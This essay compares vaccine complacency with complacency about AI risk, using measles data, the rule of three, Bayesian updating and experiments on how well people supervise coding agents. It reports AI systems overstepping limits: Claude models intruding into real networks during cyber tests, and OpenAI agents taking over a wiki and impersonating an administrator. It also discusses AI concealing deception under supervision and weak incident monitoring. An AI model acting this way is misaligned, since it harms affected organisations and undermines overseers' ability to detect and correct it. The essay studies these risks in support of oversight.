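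The order of events in the United States is unclear. The national decline began with the pandemic, so a sudden loss of fear probably did not trigger it. Amesh Adalja, an infectious disease specialist at Johns Hopkins University, told Beauchemin that the country has "an ideological problem". The explanation could differ from town to town.

### Do people who fear a disease vaccinate more?

The survey by Baumgaertner and colleagues, which used an invented disease, comes closest to isolating perceived risk. Respondents read that contact with an infected person carried a 25% chance of infection, and that a free, highly protective vaccine with minimal side effects was available nearby. These details remove distrust and inconvenience from the decision as far as a questionnaire can.

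Half would get vaccinated with no local cases, and 11% never would. For the other 39%, the decision depended on visible harm: 18% wanted to see one local case first, 14% wanted ten and 7% a hundred. A disease as infectious as measles spreads easily if more than about 5% of people are unvaccinated. The 39% would exceed that limit if they all waited, but so would the 11% who would never get vaccinated.

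The youngest respondents were the most sensitive to the number of local cases. About 40% of them would vaccinate with no local cases and 90% with a hundred, while the share among the oldest rose from 65% to 88%. Older people may need less reminding because they remember epidemics, but the same pattern would appear if they had more to fear from an infection.

The survey's design makes its headline result look stronger than it is. The researchers asked each person to name a number of cases, rather than showing different people different numbers, and the question implies that the number should matter. They did vary the severity of the disease at random, but this had only a small effect. Willingness was about five percentage points higher for a disease that could kill than for one that only made people ill, and it did not differ significantly between a disease that killed one patient in a thousand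 and one that killed one in ten.

Studies of real vaccinations also find a modest link between perceived risk and vaccination. Baumgaertner and colleagues cite an earlier meta-analysis by the psychologist Noel Brewer and colleagues, which pooled 34 studies and found that people were more likely to get vaccinated if they thought they were more likely to catch a disease or thought it was more serious. The correlation with vaccination was 0.26 for perceived likelihood, which accounted for about 7% of the variation in who got vaccinated, and 0.16 for perceived severity. The true link may be stronger, because people who have just been vaccinated have good reason to feel safe. It may also be weaker, because people who trust their doctor are probably more inclined both to fear the disease and to accept the vaccine.

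Only an experiment can separate these possibilities, and the experiments are discouraging. *Increasing Vaccination* (Brewer, Chapman and colleagues, 2018) reviewed hundreds of studies and found that few randomised trials had changed what people think and feel about vaccines, and that those few barely raised uptake. A doctor's recommendation seems to matter much more. In one study the review cites, 38% of adolescent boys had the human papillomavirus (HPV) vaccine if a doctor or nurse had recommended it to their parents, and 2% if not. That comparison isn't an experiment either, but the gap is very large.

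### What parents do after an outbreak

A leaflet handed out in a trial may be too weak to frighten anyone. An outbreak is a better test because it raises parents' sense of danger much more.

The economist Emily Oster compared American counties and found that the share of unvaccinated children fell significantly after a large whooping cough outbreak. Measles had a similar effect in California, where more than 16,000 people caught it and 75 died between 1988 and 1990. According to a summary by Baumgaertner and colleagues, vaccination rose most where media coverage was heaviest, and the response faded with time and distance. The media finding suggests that parents respond to the outbreak they hear about, which may not be the nearest one.

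Vaccination also rose during the outbreaks of 2025. Texas's registry recorded 8,189 MMR doses from January to March in the health region that includes Gaines County, up from 5,104 in the same months of 2024, according to the Texas Medical Association's *Vaccine Uptake Improves Amid Measles Momentum* (2025). That is a rise of 60%, though most Texans are not in the registry. In New Mexico, uptake rose by 55% during an outbreak of 99 cases, according to CIDRAP's *As US measles cases top 1,300, report details last year's outbreak* (2026).

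The most dramatic figure comes from Truveta, a health data company, which found in the records of nearly 83,000 Texan children under two that the share given an early MMR dose, at 6 to 11 months, rose from under 1% to 20%. But children normally get their first dose at about a year old, and the rise followed CDC advice to vaccinate earlier in places at risk. Most of these parents were doing what their doctors now recommended. They may also have been frightened, but they had not missed a dose that was due.

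Some people change their minds about vaccination. In Pennsylvania, where more than 1,100 people had caught measles by October 2026, a children's doctor described relatives and neighbours who got vaccinated after seeing a child in hospital. ABC News' *As measles continues to spread, health officials are seeing vaccine interest rise* (2026) also quotes a county health director whose staff vaccinate groups in kitchens and on porches, usually about ten people at a time and once 67. In Britain in the summer of 1978, according to the history *A Disability Act?*, so many parents who had refused the whooping cough vaccine now wanted it that the government reported a shortage.

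In Texas, there is very little sign so far that this has lasted. KXXV, a local television station, reports that kindergarten measles vaccination coverage went from 93.2% to 93.3% in the school year after the outbreak. (This series runs about a percentage point below the one for Texas given above.) In the same year, the share of kindergartners with a "conscientious exemption" from the measles vaccine rose by more than half a percentage point, the largest rise in over a decade. Texas had also made the exemption form easier to get, which may explain part of the rise. National coverage fell from 92.7% in 2023–24 to 92.4% in 2025–26, so the outbreaks of 2025 did not reverse the national decline.

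Vaccine doses can jump while the coverage rate stays flat. If parents who already planned to vaccinate do so six months early, clinics get a rush, but the number of children who eventually get the vaccine stays the same. Kindergarten figures also lag, because a baby vaccinated in 2025 won't start school until about 2030. It will take several more years to see how much the outbreaks changed vaccination rates.

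### Measles became more frightening after the vaccine

Writing in The Conversation during the American measles outbreak of 2015, the historian Elena Conis argues that parents' fear of measles grew for much of the time that the disease was becoming rarer. The usual account is that parents feared measles when it was common and lost that fear once it was rare.

In the early 1960s, despite hundreds of deaths a year, many American parents and doctors thought of measles as a normal and fairly harmless part of childhood. Even the head of the CDC described it as a disease "of only mild severity". The vaccine was met with little enthusiasm when it arrived in 1963, but it led scientists to study measles more closely, and they found it more dangerous than they had thought. Health officials, frustrated by the public's indifference, then ran a national campaign warning that measles could cause deafness,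 brain damage and death, with a disabled ten-year-old girl as its poster child. Within little more than a decade, cases were at a record low and measles was widely seen as deadly.

Conis finds the same pattern for mumps, hepatitis B, chickenpox and HPV. People joked about mumps before its vaccine came out in 1967, and they saw chickenpox as an uncomfortable rite of passage before its vaccine arrived in the 1990s.

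Measles did visible harm in 1962 but caused little fear, because people had got used to it. Fear came later, from doctors, officials and advertisements, while the harm was disappearing. This is a serious problem for the simple version of the complacency argument, and it contradicts Paul Offit's remark that parents needed no persuading when measles was common, although he may well be right about polio. People's sense of risk can therefore depend on what they are told as well as what they see, and it need not fade as long as somebody keeps telling them about the danger.

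Conis's history describes how doctors, officials and the press talked about measles, but parents may not have believed everything they heard. She accepts that the consensus about measles had weakened by 2015, and she expects outbreaks to revive the fear. Her account fits well with the recent Annenberg surveys, in which most adults thought having measles would be bad but few expected to catch it. Any complacency here is probably more about the chance of catching measles than about its severity.

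### Was there a general collapse in confidence?

Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, objected to the story for a different reason. He thought there was no general decline to explain. His Cultural Cognition Project pointed out that American coverage for the recommended childhood vaccines had held at 90% or above for over a decade, and that fewer than 1% of children had received no vaccines at all. The median number of measles cases per year from 2001 to 2012 was 60. Whooping cough had increased a great deal, but the CDC attributed this more to waning immunity from the booster, better tests and better reporting than to parents refusing vaccines. Kahan accepted that some communities had much lower coverage and deserved careful study.

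In Kahan's experiment, participants who read typical warnings about collapsing vaccination came away overestimating how many parents refuse vaccines and underestimating coverage. He thought this was dangerous, because research on taxes, charity and voting suggests that people contribute to a common good when they believe others do, and hold back when they think others are shirking. A second message, which linked doubts about vaccines to disbelief in evolution and climate change, began to divide participants along cultural lines, although people on both sides of those issues had overwhelmingly favoured vaccines.

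Kahan's reasoning about the common good conflicts with the free-rider model, in which a parent has less reason to vaccinate when everybody else does, but both effects could be real. A parent who hears that coverage is falling learns that her child is in more danger, which is a reason to vaccinate. She also learns that other families are not doing their part, which may make her less willing to do hers. Kahan measured beliefs about coverage, not whether parents vaccinated, so his experiment can't show which effect is larger.

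His figures are now out of date, and measles cases are no longer as low as 60 a year. But he was largely right about the period he covered, which suggests that forgetting was not the only cause of the later decline.

Politics already mattered before the pandemic. In a 2018 survey by Baumgaertner and colleagues, 58% of very liberal respondents and 46% of very conservative ones said they would vaccinate if there were no local cases. With a hundred cases, those figures rose to 90% and 79%, so the gap between the groups stayed at about 12 points. Moderates moved the most, from 47% to 90%. Fear of disease and political outlook therefore seem to be separate influences, and an outbreak can raise vaccination across the political spectrum without narrowing the gap between liberals and conservatives.

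Distrust may also determine whether a warning works. Debra Houry, a former chief medical officer of the CDC, told Beauchemin that a health secretary who "misspeaks on vaccines" doesn't inspire confidence. Officials in West Texas struggled to get people to talk to them even with a visible outbreak to point to.

### Four predictions for any guarded hazard

If the vaccination record holds a general lesson about safeguards, it should yield testable predictions about other fields, including AI. Four predictions seem reasonable, but the record supports some much better than others.

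1. Perceived risk follows visible harm, with a delay. The support is moderate when harm rises and weak when it falls. British parents rushed back to the whooping cough vaccine once an epidemic had arrived, and relatives in Pennsylvania got vaccinated after seeing a sick child. But Americans came to see measles as more serious while it was disappearing. The link is also loose in the short run, since fewer Americans worried about catching measles in November 2025 than in April, after months of outbreaks.

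2. When harm is rare, attention shifts to the costs of the safeguard. The support is moderate. Both British scares began when the disease was uncommon, and both concerned side effects. However, a successful vaccine keeps a disease uncommon most of the time, so almost any scare would strike during a quiet period, whether or not the quiet had anything to do with it. People can also dwell on a vaccine's costs while the disease is still killing their neighbours, as the opponents of compulsory smallpox vaccination did in Victorian England.

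3. Effort falls first where it is voluntary. The support is moderate at best. Britain left whooping cough vaccination to parents, and coverage collapsed. When a television documentary brought the same fears to the United States in 1982, coverage held up much better, and American states required the vaccine for school. But by then British researchers had already done much of the work on the vaccine's safety, so the two countries differed in more than their laws. The growth of exemptions in Texas fits the prediction, since an exemption is the voluntary part of a compulsory system. Mexico doesn't fit, because there the shortfall seems to have come from the health services.

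4. A visible event restores effort, but only in part. This has the best support of the four. Vaccination rose after outbreaks in California, in Oster's counties, in Texas and in New Mexico, and in California the rise faded. After the British epidemic of 1978, coverage needed another fourteen years to pass 90%. In Texas two children died of measles in 2025, and in the next school year a larger share of parents than before asked for an exemption from the vaccine.

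## How much an uneventful record proves

An uneventful record, a period of use in which nobody saw serious harm, is evidence of safety, so perceived risk should fall somewhat as the record grows. People are complacent when their perceived risk falls further than the evidence justifies. Probability theory gives a rough idea of how far it should fall, and for rare catastrophes the justified drop is usually small.

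### The rule of three

Suppose a hazard has the same chance *p* of causing a disaster in each of *n* trials, where a trial might be a flight, an operation or a year of use. Suppose also that the trials are independent, so that knowing the result of one gives no information about the others. The chance of getting through all *n* without a disaster is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest *p* that is reasonably compatible with a clean record, we ask when such a record would have only a 5% chance of happening:

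(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. This is the rule of three. If no events occur in *n* independent trials, the 95% upper bound on the chance of an event is about 3/*n*.

After 100 trials without a disaster, the upper bound on the chance of disaster per trial is about 3%, and after 1,000 it is about 0.3%. The bound is not an estimate of the true chance, which could be zero or 2.9% after 100 clean trials. But if the true chance were above 3%, 100 trials would pass without a disaster less than one time in twenty.

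With only a few trials, the bound is almost uselessly high. If each year counts as one trial, three quiet years rule out only yearly chances of catastrophe above 63%. That figure comes from the exact equation, because the 3/*n* shortcut fails for so few trials. Bringing the bound down to 1% would take about 300 quiet years.

### Two hypotheses and three quiet years

The rule of three ignores everything people knew before the record began. Bayes' theorem, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, takes that knowledge into account. To use illustrative numbers, suppose someone thinks AI carries either a 10% or a 0.1% chance of catastrophe each year, and considers the two equally likely. Then three years pass without a catastrophe.

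1. If the yearly chance is 10%, the probability of three quiet years is 0.9³, or 0.729.
2. If it is 0.1%, the probability is 0.999³, or 0.997.
3. Since the hypotheses started level, the probability of the dangerous one is now 0.729/(0.729 + 0.997), or about 42%.

Three quiet years lower the probability of the dangerous hypothesis only from 50% to about 42%, because they were the likely outcome under either hypothesis.

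| Quiet years | Probability of the dangerous hypothesis | Best estimate of next year's risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 5.1% |
| 3 | 42% | 4.3% |
| 10 | 26% | 2.7% |
| 20 | 11% | 1.2% |
| 30 | 4% | 0.5% |

The last column averages the two yearly risks, weighted by each hypothesis's probability. A safeguard worth having at a yearly risk of 5.1% is probably still worth having at 4.3%.

Two people who started far apart would still be far apart after the same three years. Someone who began 90% sure of the dangerous hypothesis should now be 87% sure, and someone who began 10% sure should now be about 7.5% sure.

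A quiet record is much better evidence against a high yearly risk than against a low one. If the yearly chance of catastrophe under the dangerous hypothesis had been 50%, three quiet years would have cut that hypothesis's probability from 50% to 11%. People who see falling concern about AI as correct learning are therefore right in the case of anyone who confidently predicted disaster within a year or two. But if the yearly chance had been 1%, the hypothesis's probability would have fallen only from 50% to 49%. Three quiet years are almost no evidence against a 1% yearly risk, which most people would find intolerable because it adds up to 63% over a century.

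### A million conversations are not a million trials

AI companies have only a few years of records, but they can count a great many conversations. If a million conversations pass without serious harm, the rule of three seems to put the risk below 3 in a million per conversation.

But the conversations aren't independent. Every copy of a model has the same weaknesses, so a million uneventful conversations may show only that nobody has yet come across the request or situation that exposes one. Survey statisticians have a rough correction for this. If trials come in groups of *m*, and outcomes within a group have a correlation of ρ, then *n* trials are worth about *n*/(1 + (*m* − 1)ρ) independent ones. A million conversations spread evenly over ten models, with a correlation of 0.1, are worth about 100 independent trials, so the bound rises from 3 in a million to 3 in 100. The correction is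 crude for events this rare, and the correlation here is invented, but even a modest correlation makes a huge sample worth far fewer independent trials.

In vaccination, too, an uneventful record proves little if nobody was exposed to the disease. Suppose a school has 200 unvaccinated pupils, and nobody with measles enters it for ten years. Its 2,000 pupil-years without a case would suggest a yearly risk per pupil below 0.15%, but the first infected visitor could start an outbreak that reaches most of the pupils.

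The AI incidents of 2026 also clustered. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which the company's Claude AI models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computer systems. All four happened in cybersecurity tests built by the same outside partner. Claude's instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet.

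A fifth case came from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. AISI asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Internet access was deliberately switched on, and the model ran without the cyber safeguards Anthropic puts on its generally available models. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the test's intended scope in 9 of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations.

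That is about one run in five. Yet when Anthropic searched roughly 481 million of its own transcripts, it found no incident as severe as the four it already knew about. The rate of serious incidents across all those transcripts is close to zero, but that average is a poor guide to what a model does when it has a hacking task, a live connection and no safeguards.

### Harm that nobody notices

How much an uneventful record proves also depends on what share of harmful events people detect. If they detect only a share *d*, then detecting none in *n* trials puts the upper bound on the rate near 3/(*nd*). For a company that catches one incident in ten, the bound is ten times higher than if it caught them all.

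Anthropic's search for incidents shows how easily people can miss one. The company scanned about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, and on 30 July it disclosed three incidents. The scan had missed another set of transcripts in which Claude had internet access. Staff came across these in August while gathering material for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and found a fourth incident that had gone unnoticed since January.

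This discovery led to the much larger search. A first stage looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude then reviewed. The search found all four known incidents again, which is encouraging, but four is a small number. By the reasoning behind the rule of three, a search that catches only 47% of incidents would still find all four about 5% of the time.

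People outside a company see even less. *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (Moody, September 2026) describes how OpenAI's agents took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board to work on tasks together. OpenAI seems to have known about this for many months before the public did, and anyone judging from the news would have counted those months as uneventful.

People can also see an incident and decide that it doesn't count as evidence of danger. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) repeats a complaint from the critic Nathan Calvin about a letter to Congress that Anthropic later walked back. In the letter, Anthropic attributed Claude's intrusions to the configuration error rather than to misaligned goals. The error explains how Claude reached the internet but doesn't fully explain what Claude did there. Organisations often decide in their own favour whether to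 count such near misses (events that could have caused serious harm but did not).

An AI system might hide its bad behaviour. *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure*, an essay for general readers, imagines developers who change how they train a model and then catch it deceiving them less often. The model may have become more honest, or it may have become better at deception or at judging when it would get caught. The essay compares this with Volkswagen, which programmed engines to switch on their emissions controls only during laboratory tests, so the cars emitted up to 40 times more nitrogen oxide on the road. Regulators could catch Volkswagen by testing cars on the road, but developers can't safely give an AI system a real opportunity to take control to see whether it would. A good record under supervision is therefore weaker evidence of how the system would behave unsupervised.

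### Systems that change

The rule of three assumes that *p* stays the same. This is roughly true for measles, since the virus that spread in 2025 was about as dangerous as the one in 1962. But AI companies replace their models every few months, and an old model's record is evidence about a new one only to the extent that the two are alike.

An uneventful record proves least when the danger begins only above some level of capability. Suppose a model can't cause a catastrophe until it can, say, run a long cyberattack without help. Below that level, every year will be quiet whether the technology is dangerous or safe, so in the Bayesian example the probability of the dangerous hypothesis would stay at 50% after three quiet years, or after thirty. If the observer isn't sure where the level lies, the record is weak evidence of safety. With a one-in-three chance that systems were above it for the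 whole three years, the probability falls from 50% to 48%.

*AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure* compares safety tests on weak systems to medical research that uses only laboratory mice. When the essay appeared, AI systems were not advanced enough to show the deception and manipulation that researchers wanted to study. Researchers now have some real misbehaviour to study. For example, OpenAI's agents on the German wiki imitated an administrator by registering a nearly identical username with one Cyrillic letter. But these systems may still be much weaker than the ones researchers worry about.

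Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that it is hard to put a confident limit on the risk of losing control of AI, even for the next few months, because nobody knows whether AI systems that help build better AI systems will suddenly produce something far more capable. If she is right, even a long record can go out of date quickly. Change can also make a system safer, in which case an old record full of incidents would exaggerate the danger.

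### Why people learn too much from quiet periods

People who learn about a rare danger from their own experience tend to give it too little weight. *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (2004), by Hertwig, Barron and colleagues, showed this with 100 students at the Technion. Each student faced three of six choices between two gambles. Half the students read the possible outcomes and their probabilities. The others saw two buttons, and each click drew a random outcome from the gamble behind that button. They could click as often as they liked before choosing one gamble to play for real money.

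One of the choices closely resembles the decision to pay for a safeguard. Students could accept a certain loss of 3 points or take a 10% chance of losing 32. The gamble loses 3.2 points on average, so the certain loss is slightly better. Of the students who read the odds, 64% took the certain loss, compared with 28% of those who learned by clicking. Across the six choices, the two groups differed by an average of 36 percentage points. Every difference was in the direction expected if people who learn from experience give rare events too little weight, although one was not statistically significant.

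Small samples explain much of this. The typical student clicked only about 15 times in total before choosing, and 78% of students saw the rare outcome less often than expected from its true probability. In the choice between the certain loss and the gamble, all 12 students who had seen the big loss less often than expected took the gamble, compared with 6 of the 13 who had seen it at least as often as expected.

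Rarer events are even easier to miss. An event with a 1% chance per draw is absent from 20 draws about 82% of the time (0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82). If 100 people each make 20 draws and go only by what they see, about 82 will conclude that the event doesn't happen. The other 18 will probably think it is more common than it is, because even one appearance in 20 draws is a rate of 5%.

Students also gave more weight to recent experience. The second half of a student's clicks predicted 75% of the final choices, and the first half predicted 59%. A rare event is unlikely to have happened recently, so this habit makes people underweight it even when they have seen many outcomes.

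Psychologists disagree about what the experiment shows. *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions* (Barron and Ursino, 2013) describes a reply by Craig Fox and Liat Hadar, who attributed the result to sampling error. On their view, the students reacted sensibly to what they had seen but had seen too little. Barron and Ursino argue that sampling error doesn't fully explain the underweighting. If it did, telling people the true odds should fix the problem, but a later experiment suggests that it may not. People chose repeatedly between a certain loss of 1 and a one-in-twenty chance of losing 20. At first, going by the stated odds, they tended to prefer the certain loss, but after fewer than five rounds of seeing the results they had switched to the gamble.

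Hertwig and colleagues use vaccination to show that the source of information matters. A parent who looks up the combined vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough reads that about 1 child in 14,000 has a seizure afterwards. A doctor knows the same figure but has also seen thousands of vaccinations go well. A doctor who has vaccinated 5,000 children has a 70% chance of never having seen such a seizure. So the doctor may worry too little about the side effect and the parent too much.

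The parent's view of the disease could be distorted in the opposite direction. She learns about side effects by reading, and about measles from years in which nobody she knows catches it. If the experiment's results apply to her, she will overweight the risk of side effects and underweight the risk of measles, and both errors raise the relative risk *r* in the game-theory model.

If these findings carry over to AI, people who judge a system mainly by using it should relax the most. Most people know about AI catastrophe only from descriptions, and participants in these experiments gave rare events more weight when the events were described to them. But the participants were clicking buttons for a few cents, which is very different from deciding how to run a technology. Hertwig and colleagues also counted any event with a probability of 20% or less as rare, and the catastrophes at issue here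 are far less likely than that.

### Three explanations for the same record

Even someone who avoids all these mistakes still has to explain why nothing has gone wrong. The hazard may be small, the safeguards may be working, or the system may not yet be able to do the harm. The explanations can overlap, and different ones may hold for different harms, but they lead to different expectations:

| Explanation | If the safeguards are removed | If systems become more capable |
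|---|---|---|
| The hazard is small | Still quiet | Still quiet |
| The safeguards work | Harm appears | Harm appears unless the safeguards keep up |
| The system can't yet do the harm | Still quiet for now | Harm may appear |

A company that drops a safeguard and sees no harm has evidence that the safeguard wasn't what had been preventing harm. But it might wrongly conclude that the hazard was always small, when its models were only too weak to cause trouble. To tell these two explanations apart, it has to measure directly what its models can do.

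Measles records from before 1963, when vaccination began, show that the vaccine accounts for the uneventful years that followed. The AISI test provides similar evidence about small cyber intrusions by AI. The model caused harm in 9 of 43 runs with internet access on and the safeguards off, so the hazard is real. Nobody can run a comparable test for a lasting loss of human control.

Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* uses all three explanations to argue that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment in the company's models was low. It says the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, severe and widespread misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and the company's safeguards would probably limit the harm from milder kinds. The case against unnoticed misalignment relies partly on experience with earlier Anthropic models, which is an argument from an uneventful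 record. The company lists as a limitation that capabilities and behaviour might change suddenly as models grow.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument in their October review for METR, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of the safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

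METR and Anthropic agreed on the level of risk but not on the reasons for it, and the reasons matter more for what happens next. Good safeguards can keep the risk low for as long as they last, but if the risk is low because the models are weak, it will probably rise as they improve. In that case, a developer that relaxed because METR agreed with it would do so just before it needed its safeguards most. METR's review was fairly light and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic also had the right to veto the review's publication, although it made no redactions, and Jurkovic and colleagues did not change any conclusions during the publication review.

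The previous year, METR had accepted Anthropic's claim that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low, again partly because the models' capabilities were limited. Anthropic's rating went from "very low" in 2025 to "low" in August 2026, although the two reports defined the risk slightly differently. In this case, a year without catastrophe did not lower the developer's stated estimate.

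There are signs that the protection that AI's limited capabilities provide is running out. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, covered the danger from AI that speeds up AI research. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that these models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Five days later, Anthropic wrote in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based that judgement on the overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed from current ones.

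## How people stop checking an AI system that usually works

A programmer who approves each step her coding agent takes learns about the agent from experience, as the students in Hertwig's experiment did. She may see hundreds of sensible commands before a harmful one. An individual's attention is easier to measure than an organisation's or a country's, because researchers can plant an error and count how many people notice it.

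### Automation complacency

Psychologists studied this problem, which they call automation complacency, in cockpits and control rooms long before AI agents existed. A person supervising an automated system checks it less after it has worked well, and so misses failures. As with vaccines, doing less is complacency only when it is too little for the remaining risk.

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the research in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* and found that complacency occurs when manual tasks compete with an automated one for people's attention. Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh showed this in a classic experiment published in 1993. In four 30-minute sessions of a flight simulation, participants steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated system monitored the aircraft for malfunctions. Participants had to catch the malfunctions it missed.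 The system's reliability stayed constant for some participants, at either a high or a low level, and switched between the two every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, participants with the constant system were much worse at catching its misses than those with the changeable one. When watching for malfunctions was their only task, participants caught the misses well with either system.

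People became more complacent with a steady system than with an erratic one, but only when they were busy. Young and Stanton, in *Attention and automation*, propose a different mechanism, in which a person's capacity for attention shrinks when they have too little to do. Supervising an AI agent could involve either problem, because the supervisor may be busy with another job or have nothing to do while the agent works.

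### Bugs that pass the tests

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, ran a similar test with a coding agent. Each of 36 programmers completed six short Python tasks. In two, the agent's code was correct, and in two it failed the automatic checks, with a comment explaining the problem. In the other two, the code passed the checks but had a silent defect that broke one of the stated requirements or made it fail on an unusual input. The instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functionality.

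Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with a recorded outcome, or 39%. They were almost as confident when they missed a defect as when they fixed one. In 34 of the 43 misses, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Time spent was a better indicator of whether they had found the defect. They averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they found it and 5.8 minutes where they didn't.

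A visible failure seemed to make people more attentive, but only briefly. Participants caught 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a task with a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so it needs repeating with a larger group. If it holds up, attention to an AI agent after a failure fades much faster than the rise in vaccination after an outbreak does.

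The researchers also interviewed 12 regular AI users. One examined the system's work at first but stopped after seeing it do a good job: "then I become mindless". Another said that a made-up citation "snapped me out of it". Several people checked less when little was at stake, which is a sensible use of limited time rather than inattention.

### Can a more reliable system be more dangerous?

Arbital's *Valley of Dangerous Complacency*, an entry in an online encyclopedia with many pages on AI alignment, argues that improving a system can make it more dangerous to supervise. It imagines three self-driving cars:

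- One makes the right decision 99% of the time. The driver has to grab the wheel every day, so she stays alert and her skills stay sharp.
- One is right 99.99% of the time and needs her on one day in a hundred. Watching it feels pointless, her driving gets rusty, and after a couple of months the car crashes.
- One is right 100% of the time. She relaxes, and that is fine.

The danger is greatest in the middle, where the car is good enough to make her relax but not good enough to drive alone.

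Arbital's figures imply about 100 decisions a day, so over 100 days a car that is right 99% of the time makes 100 errors, and one that is right 99.99% of the time makes one. If the driver of the better car has stopped paying attention and its one error causes a crash, the worse car is safer only if its driver catches more than 99 of its 100 errors. An alert driver might manage that, because a car drifting out of its lane is easy to notice.

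Complacency can cancel out a large gain in reliability only where people were catching nearly every error to begin with. Supervisors of coding agents catch far fewer. If they catch 39% of silent defects, as in Dissanayake's experiment, 61% stay in the code. An agent that made 40% fewer silent defects would leave no more of them than before, even if nobody checked its work, because only 60% of the original number would remain.

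Two parts of the argument still hold. People may give a trusted system bigger jobs, so that each remaining error does more damage. They may also lose the skill to step in. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) cites studies linking sustained AI use to weaker critical thinking and a reduced ability to notice abnormalities, and warns that some users may never develop the expertise that oversight requires. In Dissanayake's experiment, self-rated beginners caught 17% of silent defects and advanced programmers caught 57%, while experience with AI agents made no clear difference. If that pattern is general, programming teaches people to spot agents' mistakes much better than supervising agents does.

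### Approving almost everything

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can ask the user for permission before it takes an action. It can also present a plan for the whole task before it starts. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026), users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of plans.

We can't infer much about users' attention from the 97% approval rate unless we know how many commands they should have refused. If only one command in a thousand were dangerous, a perfect supervisor would approve 99.9% of them. Anthropic suggests that many users are approving commands by reflex, which would also produce a high rate.

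The contrast with plans is more informative, since the same people do push back on some things. But a plan is also easier to disagree with. A user can reject a plan because she prefers a different approach, whereas a routine command gives her little reason to have an opinion. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of how agents ask for approval, finds that most prompts in real products show a raw command on a single line, while plans come with much more information. The user may not be able to tell from the command what it will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of problems with agents and users' files, and finds that uninformative prompts contributed to 31 of them. A user may therefore be paying full attention and still approve a command she can't interpret.

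### The dangerous command test

To measure attention directly, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. They worked on coding tasks in an environment built for the study. They knew that someone was evaluating them, but not on what. At some point in each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. (Nothing dangerous ran.)

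Of the testers, 143, or 13.6%, refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

Anthropic had a reason to want low numbers, because it was justifying a decision to replace most of these prompts with an automated check. It also says the check helps users produce more, and reports that teams and businesses that adopted it ship about 25% more code changes. The testers had less reason to be careful than ordinary users, because the projects weren't theirs and an accident wouldn't have hurt them. But people who know they are being evaluated may try harder than usual.

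Testers caught the dangerous command less often later in a session, as complacency predicts, but the drop is small compared with the failure rate at the start. About 83% of testers approved the command even early on, before a long run of harmless prompts could have lulled them. They may have brought the habit from other work. Each tester also saw only one dangerous command, so the figures compare different people rather than tracking the same people over time. If people who click quickly get through more prompts, the late group would contain more of them, which could explain some of the drop.

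Fatigue could also explain the fall. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer who makes no mistakes for the first 25 reviews and then becomes two percentage points less reliable with each further one, down to a floor of 20%. This reviewer has no opinion about the agent, yet his performance falls much as the testers' did. When he reviewed every action, 57% of the dangerous ones got through, compared with 42% when he reviewed 64% of the actions and the rest ran without review. The simulation assumes that reviewers tire, so it doesn't show that real ones do, or how fast.

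A break should help a tired supervisor, but one who trusts the system too much needs to see it fail. Dissanayake's experiment provides some evidence that trust plays a part. Participants saw the results of their first three tasks before starting the other three. They caught 28% of the silent defects in the first round and 51% in the second, when they should have been more tired, though practice may also have helped.

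*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) also casts doubt on the idea that fewer prompts make people more careful. Yan tested 113 Americans who did not work in software. Each supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, such as answering email and arranging a trip, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. People who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of those seven. Another group set rules in advance and then saw about 11 prompts on average. When asked about one of the seven actions, this group approved it 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the people who saw every prompt. The two groups aren't strictly comparable, because the second group's own rules decided which prompts they saw, and 18 prompts may be too few to tire anyone.

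Yan's participants did far better than Anthropic's testers, at 59.6% against 13.6%. Her prompts explained each action in plain language, and more than a third of the actions were out of bounds, so participants had many to find. Her categories also included mild oversteps, such as phoning the airport to confirm a flight, which 88% of the people who saw every prompt allowed. The difference between the two results is a reason not to treat 13.6% as a general measure of human vigilance.

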